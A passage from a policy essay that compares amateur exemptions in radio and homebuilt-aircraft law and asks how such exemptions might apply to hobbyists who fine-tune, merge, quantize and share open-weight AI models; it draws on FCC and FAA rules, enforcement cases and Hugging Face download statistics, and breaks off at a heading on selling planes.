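# Amateur exemptions in technology law and where hobbyist AI should fall

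## What an amateur exemption is, and who counts as an AI hobbyist

An amateur exemption frees hobbyists from some or all of the duties that commercial actors bear for the same technology, usually on conditions. Radio, aviation and rocketry have had such exemptions for decades. An aircraft manufacturer normally has to prove its design to the aviation regulator before it sells a plane, but a hobbyist who builds one in a garage may fly it without that proof if certain conditions hold. The conditions exist because these technologies can hurt people who never chose to take part. A badly adjusted transmitter can drown out an emergency call, and a homemade plane can crash into a house.

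Artificial intelligence has hobbyists too, who download models that companies have published, modify them on home computers and share the results. The European Union and several American states now regulate AI developers, mainly with companies in mind. Lawmakers in other fields have already had to decide what such laws should require of a person at home.

### Building, operating, supplying

An amateur can build something, operate it, or supply it to other people, and a law can treat these acts differently. *The Right to Innovate* (Torrance and von Hippel, 2015) describes how this works in the United States. A person may build almost any car, but must meet detailed safety rules to drive it on a public road. On private land, with only the driver at risk, the argument for strict rules is much weaker. Someone may also build a radio transmitter or a remote-controlled aircraft, and the federal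 communications and aviation agencies get involved once it uses public spectrum or public airspace. Selling brings in other regulators. Patients may devise a treatment, try it on themselves and publish the results, but the Food and Drug Administration gains authority over them when they advertise or sell it.

Torrance and von Hippel go further and argue that federal agencies have little power over private, noncommercial making and use, because that power rests largely on Congress's authority over commerce. This seems too strong, since the Supreme Court in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) let Congress ban cannabis that patients grew at home for their own use. Their account still describes well where regulators usually step in.

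Nearly all the danger of planes and rockets comes from operating them. With software, much of the danger comes from supplying it to others, because one upload can reach a million strangers and the maker can't recall the copies.

### Four kinds of line

Lawmakers who want to spare amateurs have to say who the amateurs are, and they keep coming back to four ways of doing it.

A purpose test depends on why someone acts. American drone rules, for example, don't require people who fly strictly for recreation to hold the pilot's certificate that paid operators need. An own-work test depends on how much of the thing the person made, so a homebuilt plane qualifies for lighter rules only if amateurs did more than half the work of building it. A size threshold depends on a measurable quantity, regardless of who is acting or why. In the United States, the smallest rockets need no federal authorization.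 A release line applies once someone supplies the thing to others and leaves private building and use unregulated, as with a home-devised treatment that its inventor has not yet tried to sell.

Purpose is the hardest of these to check, because people can work for both money and fun. Von Hippel's *Free Innovation*, an excerpt published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, distinguishes household inventors who let anyone copy their designs from aspiring entrepreneurs who hope, at least in part, to sell theirs. The same work could pass or fail a purpose test depending on whether the inventor hopes to sell it, and the result could change when a first buyer gets in touch. A size threshold avoids guesswork about motives, but it doesn't account for how careful someone is.

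### Why spare amateurs at all

The oldest argument for amateur exemptions is that hobbyists mostly endanger themselves. Samuelson's *Freedom to tinker* describes tinkering as something people were long free to do without regulation, as long as they did not harm others. The argument depends mostly on that condition, which Torrance and von Hippel also accept, so it does not cover a hobbyist whose rocket lands in a neighbor's garden.

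Von Hippel has done most to put numbers on the argument from invention. He and several other researchers surveyed adults in three countries and found that 6.1 percent in the United Kingdom, 5.2 percent in the United States and 3.7 percent in Japan create or modify products for their own use. The average innovator spent roughly $1,500 to $1,800 a year, counting time as well as cash, and the estimated American total was $20.2 billion a year. Dividing that total by the average implies nearly 12 million people.

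Most of the projects were shop tools, sports gear, home fittings and the like. Vehicles made up 7.0 percent of the American projects and medical projects 7.9 percent. The surveys are therefore good evidence that household invention happens on a large scale, but rather thin evidence about inventions that can injure a stranger. They also cast some doubt on the common claim that amateurs are too few to matter, which may well be true of homebuilt planes but needs checking for each technology.

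The cost of compliance is a stronger reason for an exemption. Torrance and von Hippel use the example of a rule requiring a crash test for every modified car. A car company would treat the test as a normal expense, but almost nobody who modifies cars at home could afford it. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* models the same idea for small businesses. In the simplest version, a rule costs a business a fixed amount F plus c per unit of activity, and prevents harm worth b per unit. Imposing the rule on a business with activity s makes sense only if bs > F + cs, that is, if s > F/(b − c).

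Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety test costs $20,000 whoever orders it, and that the rule then costs $10 and prevents $50 of expected harm for every hour of flight. The test pays for itself after 500 hours, so requiring it makes sense for an airline but not for someone who flies thirty hours a year. Bradford's own conclusion is more hesitant than the model, because an exemption also has the running costs of defining the exempt group and checking who belongs to it.

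Homes are also hard to police. Torrance and von Hippel note that regulators would never detect much of what happens there, and that some of it is so common that enforcement would be impractical or unpopular. The US Supreme Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* that officers need a warrant even to point a thermal camera at a house.

Economists have a good argument against exempting small firms. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) points out that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm because they are exempt and because the exemption draws harmful activity toward them. For example, China shut down small businesses that contributed a vastly disproportionate amount of water pollution, and American air quality appears to have worsened when production shifted to small new plants that inspectors rarely visited. Small operators are also harder to deter with fines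 or lawsuits, since they can't pay more than they have. In Kaplow's model, the best policy can be to have no exemption, however high the costs of compliance.

How far this applies to hobbyists depends on how the exemption defines them. A factory can stay small to escape a rule, but it can't easily become a hobby, so an exemption that excludes paid work would prevent much of the shifting Kaplow describes. The point about harm per unit still applies, because a drone hits a bystander just as hard on a recreational flight as on a paid job, and the hobbyist may be no better able to pay damages.

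### What an AI hobbyist does

A modern AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds. Some companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, as the Chinese company Alibaba does with many of its Qwen models. Models with published weights are called open-weight models, and anyone can download, run and modify them.

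An open-weights model is less open than an open-source one. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, releasing weights without the code and data leaves the original developer's choices as the defaults for everyone downstream. Hobbyists often modify models without being able to inspect how they were made.

A hobbyist might want a model that writes in the style of old sea stories. They go to Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, and pick one small enough for their PC's graphics card. They then collect a few thousand long passages and fine-tune the model on them, which means training it further on new data to change its behavior. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did.

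Adjusting every number in the model takes more memory than most home computers have, so hobbyists usually train an adapter, a small add-on file. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The model's weights sit in large tables, and a typical table W might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged, and the model uses W + BA instead, where B has 4,096 rows and perhaps 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only A and B, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one percent as many as W. Anyone who has the same base model can load the add-on file and get the sea stories.

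The computing used in training is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of sea stories therefore takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷, or 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A good gaming card can do that in several hours. The threshold in California's frontier AI law is 10²⁶ FLOP, about two hundred million times as much.

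Many hobbyists never train a model. Some merge existing models, for instance by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Others quantize models, which means compressing them by storing each number less precisely. An 8-billion-parameter model that takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per number fits into about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Publishing the results takes a free account and an upload. Training the sea-story model counts as building it, chatting with it as operating it, and uploading it as supplying it.

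Running an agent is a riskier kind of operating. An AI agent is a model connected to tools and accounts so that it can take many steps without a person approving each one. A hobbyist might give an agent access to an email account, a calendar and a web browser and leave it to sort messages and book appointments overnight. Whether the model runs at home or the hobbyist pays a company for access to one, the agent can write to people who do not know it exists.

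Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use a broader term, downstream developers, for anyone who alters someone else's model, from individuals to large corporations. They warn that a modification can raise risk, on purpose or by accident, by making the model more capable or by weakening its safety features, and that people who know too little about the underlying model may be unable to find the danger. The crash-test problem applies here too, because the sea-story author can't afford the tests that a large developer can run to check whether a new version has picked up a dangerous skill.

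### How many people do this

The best numbers come from Hugging Face, but they don't separate hobbyists from engineers at work. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had 13 million users in 2025. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* gives 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January.

Hundreds of thousands of these are modified versions of somebody else's model. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing every day. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. The two counts probably define a derivative differently. In March, Hugging Face found about 113,000 Qwen derivatives by a strict count and more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged with the name. Most derivatives are made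 outside the company that released the original model. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) found that Qwen's own team published 54 of the 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models at home.

theCUBE Research reports that 85.6 percent of published models have only ever had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5 percent of repositories account for 99.2 percent of all downloads. A regulator who wrote to every uploader would mostly reach people whose models hardly anyone uses.

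The few models that catch on can come from one person. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the site's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and, when ranking developers, ignored downloads of models more than a year old, which are often automatic. On that basis, a single user account, Bingsu, had 5.3 percent of all downloads, compared with 6.5 percent for Google. Bingsu's downloads came from two small models that find faces, hands and other objects in pictures. This fits poorly with Bradford's model, in which the harm a rule prevents grows with the size of whoever must obey it, because the reach of a published file has little to do with the size of its maker.

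The most-cited figure on amateurs comes from the same study, in which Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models from independent or unaffiliated users rose from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, while companies' share fell from about 70 percent to 37 percent. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the unaffiliated share was 33.8 percent. Among the most-downloaded models, 12.2 percent of 2025 downloads went to quantized models, 8.8 percent to models that used LoRA or similar methods, and 1.3 percent to merged models.

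The 39 percent figure is shaky and probably overstates hobby work. In another breakdown of the same project's data, published by The Decoder, individual users accounted for only 13.9 percent of 2025 downloads. The share depends partly on whether a download of a hobbyist's compressed copy of Qwen is credited to the hobbyist or to Alibaba, and Longpre and colleagues regard either answer as valid. Downloads are also a rough measure of human use, since a lot of software fetches models automatically and, as The AI Wire notes, coding agents now do the same.

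The label "user" is also unreliable. The project's dashboard data on Hugging Face lists the maker of the model Kimi K2 as an unaffiliated user, but the maker is Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies.

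## Amateur radio: an exam, a call sign and no pay

American law has recognized amateur radio since 1912. Radio amateurs, often called hams, talk to one another over the air, run emergency networks and build or modify much of their own equipment. They can transmit with up to 1,500 watts, hundreds of times the power of a walkie-talkie, on equipment that no laboratory has tested.

Radio needs rules because everyone shares the same medium. Sussman (2019), in *Managing the Wireless Communication Commons at Multiple Scales*, compares a frequency to a room in which several pairs of people are talking. Everyone manages if they speak quietly and stand well apart, but if a few pairs start shouting, nobody can follow a conversation. Loudness stands for transmitter power, and the space between pairs for the distance between stations. Nothing physical stops a person with a transmitter from using any frequency,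 and a strong signal disrupts that frequency for as long as it lasts for other people nearby, who may be pilots or ambulance crews.

### The wavelengths nobody wanted

Before 1912 an American could put a transmitter on the air without permission. The Titanic sank that April, after some nearby ships had failed to pick up its distress calls, and Congress passed the Radio Act in August. Sussman describes the act as limiting radio to military and marine use, which is roughly true of the wavelengths people valued. Amateurs and other private stations that did no commercial business had to use wavelengths of 200 meters or shorter, which means frequencies of 1.5 million cycles per second (1.5 megahertz, MHz) or higher, and could feed no more than one kilowatt into the transformer.

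In the early 1920s amateurs discovered that short waves could cross oceans, because the upper atmosphere bends them back to the ground. Engineers had believed that longer waves traveled farther and that wavelengths below 200 meters were nearly worthless. In November 1923 amateurs in Connecticut exchanged messages with one in Nice on about 100 meters. Companies and governments soon began using short waves too, and an international conference in 1927 left the amateurs with a set of narrow bands.

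The 1912 rules already separated stations by purpose, since a station doing real business could use better wavelengths than a hobbyist with identical equipment. But being an amateur was then mostly a disadvantage.

### Getting a license

Today's rules are in Part 97 of the regulations of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that manages all radio use outside the federal government. eCFR's *Amateur Radio Service* starts with five purposes: a voluntary noncommercial service that is especially valuable in emergencies, progress in radio technique, better skills among operators, a reserve of trained people, and international goodwill. All five benefit people other than the hobbyist, and the list leaves out enjoyment, which is presumably why most people join.

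Part 97 defines an amateur as an authorized person "interested in radio technique solely with a personal aim and without pecuniary interest." The wording closely follows an international treaty, the Radio Regulations, so the FCC isn't entirely free to change it. As Sussman notes, the treaty also obliges governments to check that amateurs are competent, and the United States does this with written exams. A newcomer can work up through three classes of license.

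| Class | Exam | Where the holder may transmit | Licensees, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 35 questions, 26 right to pass | All amateur frequencies above 30 MHz and small parts of the shortwave bands | 361,436 |
| General | Another 35 questions, 26 right to pass | Most of the shortwave amateur bands as well | 184,911 |
| Amateur Extra | Another 50 questions, 37 right to pass | All amateur frequencies | 157,889 |

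These counts come from the American Radio Relay League (ARRL 2026), the hobby's national association. Its total on April 10 was 735,304, including about 31,000 people in two older license classes that the FCC no longer issues. ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Population Grows Slightly in 2018* (2019) gives a total of 755,430 for the end of 2018. Different people compiled the two figures, but the hobby has probably shrunk a little.

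Amateurs run the exams themselves. Each session needs at least three volunteer examiners accredited by an approved coordinating organization. They must be adults, can't test their own relatives, and can't serve if the FCC has ever revoked or suspended their license. They may recover out-of-pocket costs from candidates but earn nothing. In 2015 ARRL alone sponsored 7,358 sessions, according to ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Numbers Continue to Soar*. The FCC can still retest any license holder and cancel the license if they fail or don't turn up.

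Examiners draw the questions from a public pool at least ten times as long as the exam. An applicant for a Technician license can therefore read every possible question beforehand and may pass on memory alone. Passing is decent evidence that someone has read the rules, but much weaker evidence that they can build a clean transmitter.

Even an easy exam probably keeps some people out, which matters when considering an exam for AI users. The FCC stopped testing Morse code in 2007, and the number of licensees then grew every year for about a decade, as ARRL's *Another Outstanding Year for Amateur Radio Licensing* describes. Other things changed in those years too, so dropping the Morse test may not explain all of the growth.

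An amateur license costs little. The application fee is $35, and a license normally lasts ten years. On December 3, 2026, the FCC ordered an increase to $45, the first since it introduced the fee in 2022. According to ARRL's *FCC Increases Amateur Application Fees for Inflation* (2026), the new fee takes effect thirty days after the order appears in the Federal Register, and the FCC had no choice about the increase because Congress wrote the inflation formula.

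### Who answers for a transmission

Whenever an amateur station transmits, it must have a control operator, the licensed person responsible for everything the station sends. The FCC presumes that this is the station's licensee unless the station's records show otherwise. If they are two different people, both are equally responsible. A friend without a license may speak into the microphone, but only while the control operator is present and continuously supervising.

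Some stations transmit with nobody at the controls. The most familiar are repeaters, which pick up weak signals and send them out again on another channel, often from a hilltop. Part 97 permits such automatic control only for listed types of station, such as repeaters, beacons and satellites. If an FCC regional director notifies the operator that an automatic station is causing harmful interference, the operator must stop automatic control and can't resume it without the director's approval. A repeater's control operator is not accountable for illegal messages that the repeater inadvertently passes on. People on the ground must be able to shut off an amateur satellite's transmitters by remote command.

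Amateurs have more latitude to link repeaters than some other users of two-way radio. In August 2026 the FCC served a notice of violation on a Georgia man, Gary Beckstedt, for linking nearly two dozen repeaters over the internet in the General Mobile Radio Service, a licensed service for family and personal use that has no exam. Beckstedt also holds an amateur license, and the amateur rules allow linked repeaters. According to ARRL's *FCC Cites GMRS Licensee for Illegal Linked Repeater Network* (2026), the FCC's stated reason was scarcity, not the lack of an exam. More than 300,000 licensees and millions of other users share eight pairs of repeater frequencies.

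Each station has a call sign, such as WA7CQ, and the operator must transmit it at the end of every exchange and at least every ten minutes during one. The FCC's license database links the call sign to a named person. Licensees must give the FCC current mailing and email addresses, and they can lose their license if official emails bounce because the address is wrong.

Amateurs also may not encode messages to hide their meaning. They may use publicly documented digital formats, and they may encode control signals for satellites and model craft. In its answers to common questions, the FCC tells amateurs that the law doesn't protect the privacy of their transmissions.

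Call signs and open messages let strangers help enforce the rules. Anyone with a receiver can hear who is transmitting and whether they are using the radio for business, such as running a taxi company. Sussman points out that the FCC relies on complaints because it can't monitor every frequency everywhere, and that people who lose a channel to a rule-breaker have a good reason to complain.

### Equipment that nobody has tested

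A company that wants to sell a Wi-Fi router in the United States must first have it certified. Amateurs, as the FCC puts it, "design, construct, modify, and repair their stations," and its equipment approval program generally doesn't apply to their transmitters. Part 97 instead regulates the signals they transmit. Amateurs must use the least power that will do the job and never more than 1,500 watts. Technician licensees may use no more than 200 watts on their shortwave frequencies.

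The rules also limit stray signals outside the intended channel. On newer shortwave equipment, these must be at least 43 decibels (about 20,000 times) weaker than the main signal, so a 1,500-watt station may leak at most about 75 milliwatts. Nobody measures this before the station goes on the air, but if stray signals interfere with someone else's reception, the amateur has to fix the problem.

Under an older courtesy rule, amateurs who know that their signal disrupts neighbors' broadcast reception on well-designed receivers must keep off the offending frequency from 8 to 10:30 every evening and for part of Sunday. The rules require a test of the operator but not of the equipment, which seems a sensible trade-off for a transmitter because a bad signal is usually audible, has an identifiable source, and does no further harm once the operator switches off.

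Recent changes to Part 97 have been small and have not affected the exam requirement, the call sign or the rule on money. In December 2025 the FCC deleted minor provisions about amplifiers and exam coordinators. In January 2026 it revised the rules for the 60-meter band, which amateurs share with government stations. Amateurs can now use a 15-kilohertz strip of it at up to 9.15 watts of radiated power, alongside four separate channels with a limit of 100 watts.

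### No pay, and no messages for the boss

Section 97.113 bars amateurs from transmitting for hire or for any material compensation, direct or indirect. It also bars messages in which the licensee or control operator has a financial interest, including "communications on behalf of an employer." A florist with an amateur license can chat with another amateur about antennas from the shop but can't radio a delivery driver about an order, even if the driver is also licensed. Nor can amateurs regularly send messages that another radio service could reasonably carry.

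The no-pay rule has a few exceptions. Teachers may use a station in class while on salary, and amateurs may occasionally advertise used radio gear to one another. A club may pay the operator of a station that sends Morse practice and bulletins for at least 40 hours a week. David Sumner, then ARRL's chief executive, acknowledged in *It Seems to Us* (2009) that the FCC wrote this last exception specifically for ARRL's station.

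Sumner was writing because hospitals had become interested in amateur radio. The equipment is cheap, the license isn't hard to get, and the radios work when the phone network is down. A manager with a tight budget could provide backup communications by getting some employees licensed and buying them radios. In July 2009 an FCC official confirmed to a hospital employee that staff could not transmit on the hospital's behalf while on duty, and added that the same rule applied off duty.

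As a result, an unpaid volunteer from the local radio club could take part in a hospital's practice drill, but a nurse with an amateur license couldn't if they worked there. In a real disaster, with normal systems down and lives at risk, the same nurse could use any radio available.

In February 2010 the American Hospital Association asked for a blanket waiver. That summer the FCC's *Amendment of the Commission's Rules Regarding Amateur Radio Service Communications* (2010) went further and changed the rule for everyone. Since September 2010 amateurs have been able to transmit for an employer during an emergency drill and during the equipment tests immediately before it. Drills without a government sponsor are limited to one hour a week, except that twice a year they may run for up to 72 hours, for a total of a little under 200 hours a year.

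Several amateurs objected. One predicted a "backdoor" transfer of frequencies to hospitals. Others expected hospitals to drop commercial radio systems in favor of cheaper amateur gear, or to pressure staff into getting licenses and misusing them. Another argued that the FCC had no authority to make the change because of the treaty's words "without pecuniary interest."

The FCC answered the treaty argument well, pointing out that the same treaty encourages governments to let amateurs prepare for disaster relief. Its answer on pressure from employers was weaker. It said that licensees must follow their licenses whatever their employers tell them, and that it didn't expect employers to overreach. That may offer little protection to an employee who fears for their job. The time limits are probably the main safeguard, since a hospital can't run its daily communications on one hour a week.

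Amateurs had long wanted a simple published list of what they could and couldn't transmit. The FCC considered this in 1993 and declined, for two reasons that its answers to common questions still repeat. The list would need thousands of examples, and keeping it up to date would involve the agency too much in the hobby's daily life. So amateurs have to judge for themselves whether a message is for pay, for their own profit or for their employer's profit.

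A list probably wouldn't have helped the hospitals, because the words about employers were clear. Sumner thought most people who wrote to the FCC for clarification were hoping for a different answer. The FCC caused some of the confusion itself by saying in 1999 and 2006 that emergency workers on paid duty could transmit during disaster relief, because their pay was for the relief work and not for the radio messages.

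### Companies that sold to everyone

The more serious abuse came from companies that sold powerful amplifiers to people who plugged them into citizens band (CB) radios. CB is a set of 40 channels around 27 MHz that Americans can use without an individual license, at about 4 watts for ordinary voice. It became a craze in the 1970s, especially among truckers, and many users wanted more power. Amateurs could legally use powerful amplifiers, so the companies sold them as amateur equipment.

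In 1978 the FCC responded by requiring approval for most amplifiers on sale and refusing it to any that worked between 24 and 35 MHz. That range includes the CB channels and two amateur bands, so for almost three decades law-abiding amateurs bought amplifiers that didn't cover frequencies they were allowed to use. In 2006 the FCC narrowed the range to 26 to 28 MHz, which excludes the amateur bands.

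An approved amplifier also can't strengthen a signal by more than 15 decibels, a factor of about 32. Even if someone defeated the frequency block, the amplifier would boost a 4-watt CB radio to only about 126 watts, far short of 1,500. The FCC must refuse approval if a buyer could easily modify the amplifier to work on the blocked frequencies. Amateurs who build an amplifier for an amateur station don't need approval, so these limits restrict selling but not home building.

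The limits haven't ended the practice. In 2014 the FCC proposed a $22,000 fine for a New York CB user who ran an amplifier and ignored repeated warnings, according to ARRL's *FCC Ups the Ante in Proposing Huge Fine on CB Operator* (2014).

Sellers did something similar with whole radios. The amateur 10-meter band starts at 28 MHz, just above CB, and stores stocked "10-meter" radios that a buyer could convert to CB with a simple internal change. The FCC warned in 1996 that such radios needed approval. Its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2004) proposed a $125,000 fine for Pilot Travel Centers, a chain of truck stops whose customers were probably not, for the most part, radio amateurs. Pilot settled for $90,000 without admitting wrongdoing, as CCJ's *Pilot settles FCC case with $90,000 payment* reports.

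The largest case involved drones. Hobbyists who fly by live video need a small transmitter on the aircraft, and the online store HobbyKing sold dozens of transmitter models. Some worked on both amateur and other frequencies. According to ARRL's *FCC Fines HobbyKing Nearly $3 Million for Marketing Unauthorized Drone Transmitters*, the store marketed some of these as amateur radio equipment, and a 2017 ARRL complaint helped start the FCC's investigation.

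The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2020) covers 65 uncertified models. Twelve used restricted bands reserved for federal systems, including some that aviation depends on, and three were powerful enough to threaten the radar that detects dangerous wind near airports. The FCC fined HobbyKing $12,250 for each of 50 models and the legal maximum of $147,290 for each of the 15 most dangerous. It added $39,278 because HobbyKing did not fully answer its questions, for a total of $2,861,128.

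HobbyKing argued that no rule covered "versatile" equipment that worked both on and off the amateur bands. The FCC replied that only equipment confined to amateur frequencies is exempt from approval. Otherwise any manufacturer could avoid testing by adding an amateur channel to its product. The FCC was surely right, because Part 97 drops the test of the device on the grounds that a licensed person is responsible for it, and an online store doesn't know whether its customers have passed the exam. In June 2021 the FCC refused to reconsider the fine, as ARRL's *FCC Reaffirms Nearly $3 Million Fine for Marketing Unauthorized Drone Transmitters* (2021) describes.

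### Cheap handhelds

Licensing rules are much harder to enforce against unlicensed users than against a store. Chinese-made handheld radios such as the Baofeng UV-5R cost around $25 and transmit on amateur frequencies, and many have also worked on channels that belong to police, fire departments and businesses. Anyone may buy one and listen, but transmitting on the amateur bands requires a license, which the seller doesn't have to ask for. In 2018 the FCC cited an American seller, Amcrest, for marketing a Baofeng radio that could operate outside the limits of its approval. Nobody has a good count of how many people transmit on these radios without a license.

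Sussman quotes a popular study manual that tells beginners that amateurs easily recognize people who haven't passed the exam, and warns unlicensed users that "you won't fit in and you won't have fun." Sussman thinks the legal penalties matter more. Neither is likely to worry someone who has never heard of amateur radio and bought two handhelds to talk to a brother across a campsite.

### Fines for interference

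Licensed amateurs break the rules too, and not always out of malice. In July 2021 Jason Frawley, who holds the call sign WA7CQ, transmitted on a frequency that firefighters were using to direct aircraft over a 1,000-acre wildfire in Idaho. He was warning them about hazards at a radio site. The officer running fire operations had to leave the fire and drive to the airstrip where Frawley was to tell him to stop. Frawley disputed the count of eight transmissions, saying he had made six, lasting less than a minute in total, and had meant to help.

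The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2025) fined Frawley $34,000: $10,000 for each of two days of transmitting without authorization and $7,000 for each of two days of interference. The FCC held that interference is willful if the person meant to transmit, whatever the reason, so it did not need to decide whether he was malicious. One commissioner dissented. The fine looks harsh for a minute of misguided help, but the firefighters couldn't use the channel while he was on it.

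Frawley also argued that he should have received a warning first, but the FCC answered that it doesn't owe licensees one. People and companies without a license generally get a formal warning before any fine, so an amateur license exposes its holder to quicker punishment. HobbyKing, for example, received a warning in 2016, two years before the FCC proposed its penalty.

Deliberate jamming brings fines of about the same size. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2023) proposed $24,000 for a California amateur, Philip Beaudet, for disrupting a club's regular on-air meeting and failing to give his call sign. CB users, who take no exam, face similar fines. Amateur Radio Newsline's *FCC Proposes $25,000 Fine Against CB Operator* (2025) reports one proposed for an Illinois man in 2025. Few cases are published compared with the 735,000 amateur licensees, but the FCC depends on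 complaints, so the number of published cases is a poor guide to how common interference is.

Collecting a fine can take years. The FCC fined an amateur, Brian Crow, $11,500 in 2015 for interference it had traced to his home. He didn't pay, and the government sued. In Compliance reported that Crow settled by agreeing to pay $7,000 and to drop from an Amateur Extra license to a Technician license for six months. He would get the higher license back if he stayed out of trouble.

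## Homebuilt aircraft: the builder must do most of the work

A homebuilt aircraft is one made by hobbyists from their own design, purchased plans or a kit. In 2012 the United States had nearly 33,000 of them, about a tenth of its general aviation fleet (civil aircraft outside the airlines and charter companies). As in amateur radio, the law requires the operator to pass tests but exempts the machine from most of the usual approvals. In return, amateurs must have done more than half of the building work, and nobody may charge passengers for a flight.

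### What a factory plane needs

A company that wants to sell an ordinary light plane needs three kinds of approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It first needs a type certificate, which it gets by showing that the design meets federal standards, such as those for structural strength, stall behavior and fire protection. It then needs approval to produce copies, to ensure that every plane matches the design. Finally, each plane needs its own airworthiness certificate. The process usually takes years and costs millions of dollars.

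Homebuilders don't need design or production approval, only a special airworthiness certificate in the experimental category, which also covers racing planes and research prototypes. The FAA's guidance document *Certification and Operation of Amateur-Built Aircraft* (1983) explains that the agency doesn't approve the designs because writing standards for so many one-off aircraft would be impractical, and because it didn't want overly strict requirements to hold amateurs back. Builders may choose any engine, propeller or material, though the agency recommends approved parts for the main structure.

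According to the FAA's *Amateur-Built Aircraft Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2008), early federal law required airworthiness certificates only for aircraft in interstate commerce, but in the 1930s many states extended the requirement to every aircraft, which in effect outlawed homebuilding. Oregon was the last to do so, in 1941. After the war, hobbyists won temporary certificates that they had to renew every six months, and a permanent amateur-built category followed in 1952.

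### More than half the tasks

Section 21.191(g) of the federal aviation regulations, in eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*, requires amateurs to have fabricated and assembled "the major portion" of the aircraft and to have taken on the project "solely for their own education or recreation." This combines an own-work test with a purpose test. The FAA puts most of its effort into the own-work test, probably because it is easier to find out who built an aircraft than why they built it.

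The FAA interprets "major portion" as more than 50 percent of the fabrication and assembly tasks, which is why people call the requirement the 51 percent rule. Fabrication means working on a part or material to bring it closer to its finished state, for instance by cutting, bending, drilling or gluing, and assembly means putting the parts together.

A checklist breaks the plane down into these tasks. The cockpit section of an older version, in the FAA's *Commercial Assistance During Construction of Amateur-Built Aircraft* (1996), has separate lines for making the seats, installing the seats, making the instrument panel and installing the panel with its instruments. An evaluator marks who did each one. Counting tasks avoids disputes about hours and prices, but it can give a quick job the same weight as a month of careful work. (The EU's rule for modified AI models instead measures computing,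 with a cutoff of one third.)

Most homebuilders now start from a kit, so the manufacturer has already done some of the tasks. The FAA's *Certification and Operation of Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2009) explains how this limits paid help. If a kit involves 100 tasks and the manufacturer has done 40, the builder must do more than 50, so paid helpers can do fewer than 10. If the manufacturer has done 49, the builder must do all of the remaining 51.

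The percentages exclude much of the plane. Nobody expects amateurs to make engines, propellers, wheels, brakes or standard bolts. Builders may also pay for unlimited help with painting, upholstery and avionics (the cockpit electronics). Someone can therefore buy the engine, hire shops to wire the avionics and paint the plane, and still have done "the major portion" of the work.

Unpaid help from another builder doesn't count as commercial assistance. A paid instructor may demonstrate a task, but the builder gets credit only for doing it afterward. Builders get no credit for work on major parts salvaged from a factory plane, which stops people from restoring an old Cessna and registering it as a homebuilt.

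*FAA 51% Rule*, a guide from the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), the main American homebuilders' organization, slightly misstates the test. It describes the test as making 51 percent of the parts and doing 51 percent of the assembly. That is stricter than the FAA's test, which adds fabrication and assembly together.

### The conditions

Builders have to prove what they did. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft* lists the paperwork, which includes a builder's log and a notarized eligibility statement. Most builders back up the log with photographs. The 1996 version of the statement listed a penalty for lying of up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

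An FAA inspector, or an FAA-authorized private representative who may charge a fee, then examines the finished plane with its panels open. Either one checks the workmanship and the log but not the design, and can refuse a certificate if the plane isn't safe to fly.

The FAA also used to inspect homebuilts during construction, before the builder closed up the wings and fuselage. It cut back these inspections in 1983, partly to save staff time and partly because builders had begun asking experienced volunteers to look over their work. The FAA now recommends these volunteer inspections but does not require them. Aviation authorities in other countries require approval of the project before it starts and inspections along the way.

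The new plane must next complete a flight-test period of 25 hours, or 40 if the FAA hasn't certified its combination of engine and propeller. The pilot must stay over open water or thinly populated land with little air traffic, usually within 25 miles of the home airfield, and can't take passengers. The test period probably protects bystanders more than any other condition does, because a new homebuilt is most likely to fail in its first hours. But the builder alone certifies that the testing is complete, with an entry in the plane's logbook, and doesn't have to show the FAA the results.

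After that, the plane can leave the test area and carry passengers who don't pay. It must have the word "experimental" near each entrance, and any plane with more than one seat must display a notice that it "does not comply with Federal safety regulations for standard aircraft." Passengers can read the notice and decide whether to get in, but it doesn't protect people on the ground. Until 1998 the FAA generally kept homebuilts away from densely populated areas. It then began allowing them to take off and land there, and soon to fly over those areas on the way to somewhere else.

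The ban on carriage for hire, which was meant to keep businesses out, has also made it harder for amateurs to learn to fly their planes safely. A pilot moving to an unfamiliar homebuilt needs lessons in a similar one, but an instructor who owned such a plane generally couldn't charge students to fly in it. In 2012 federal accident investigators found that this was one reason such training was hard to get.

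The FAA now makes some exceptions. Owners may pay an instructor for lessons in their own planes. An instructor who supplies both the plane and the lessons needs FAA permission, called a letter of deviation authority. Letters issued under the old rules expired on December 1, 2026, and the FAA won't renew them (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Experimental Aircraft LODAs Expire Today*). Instructors have to apply again at least 60 days before they plan to start and include a detailed training program.

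### Selling the plane

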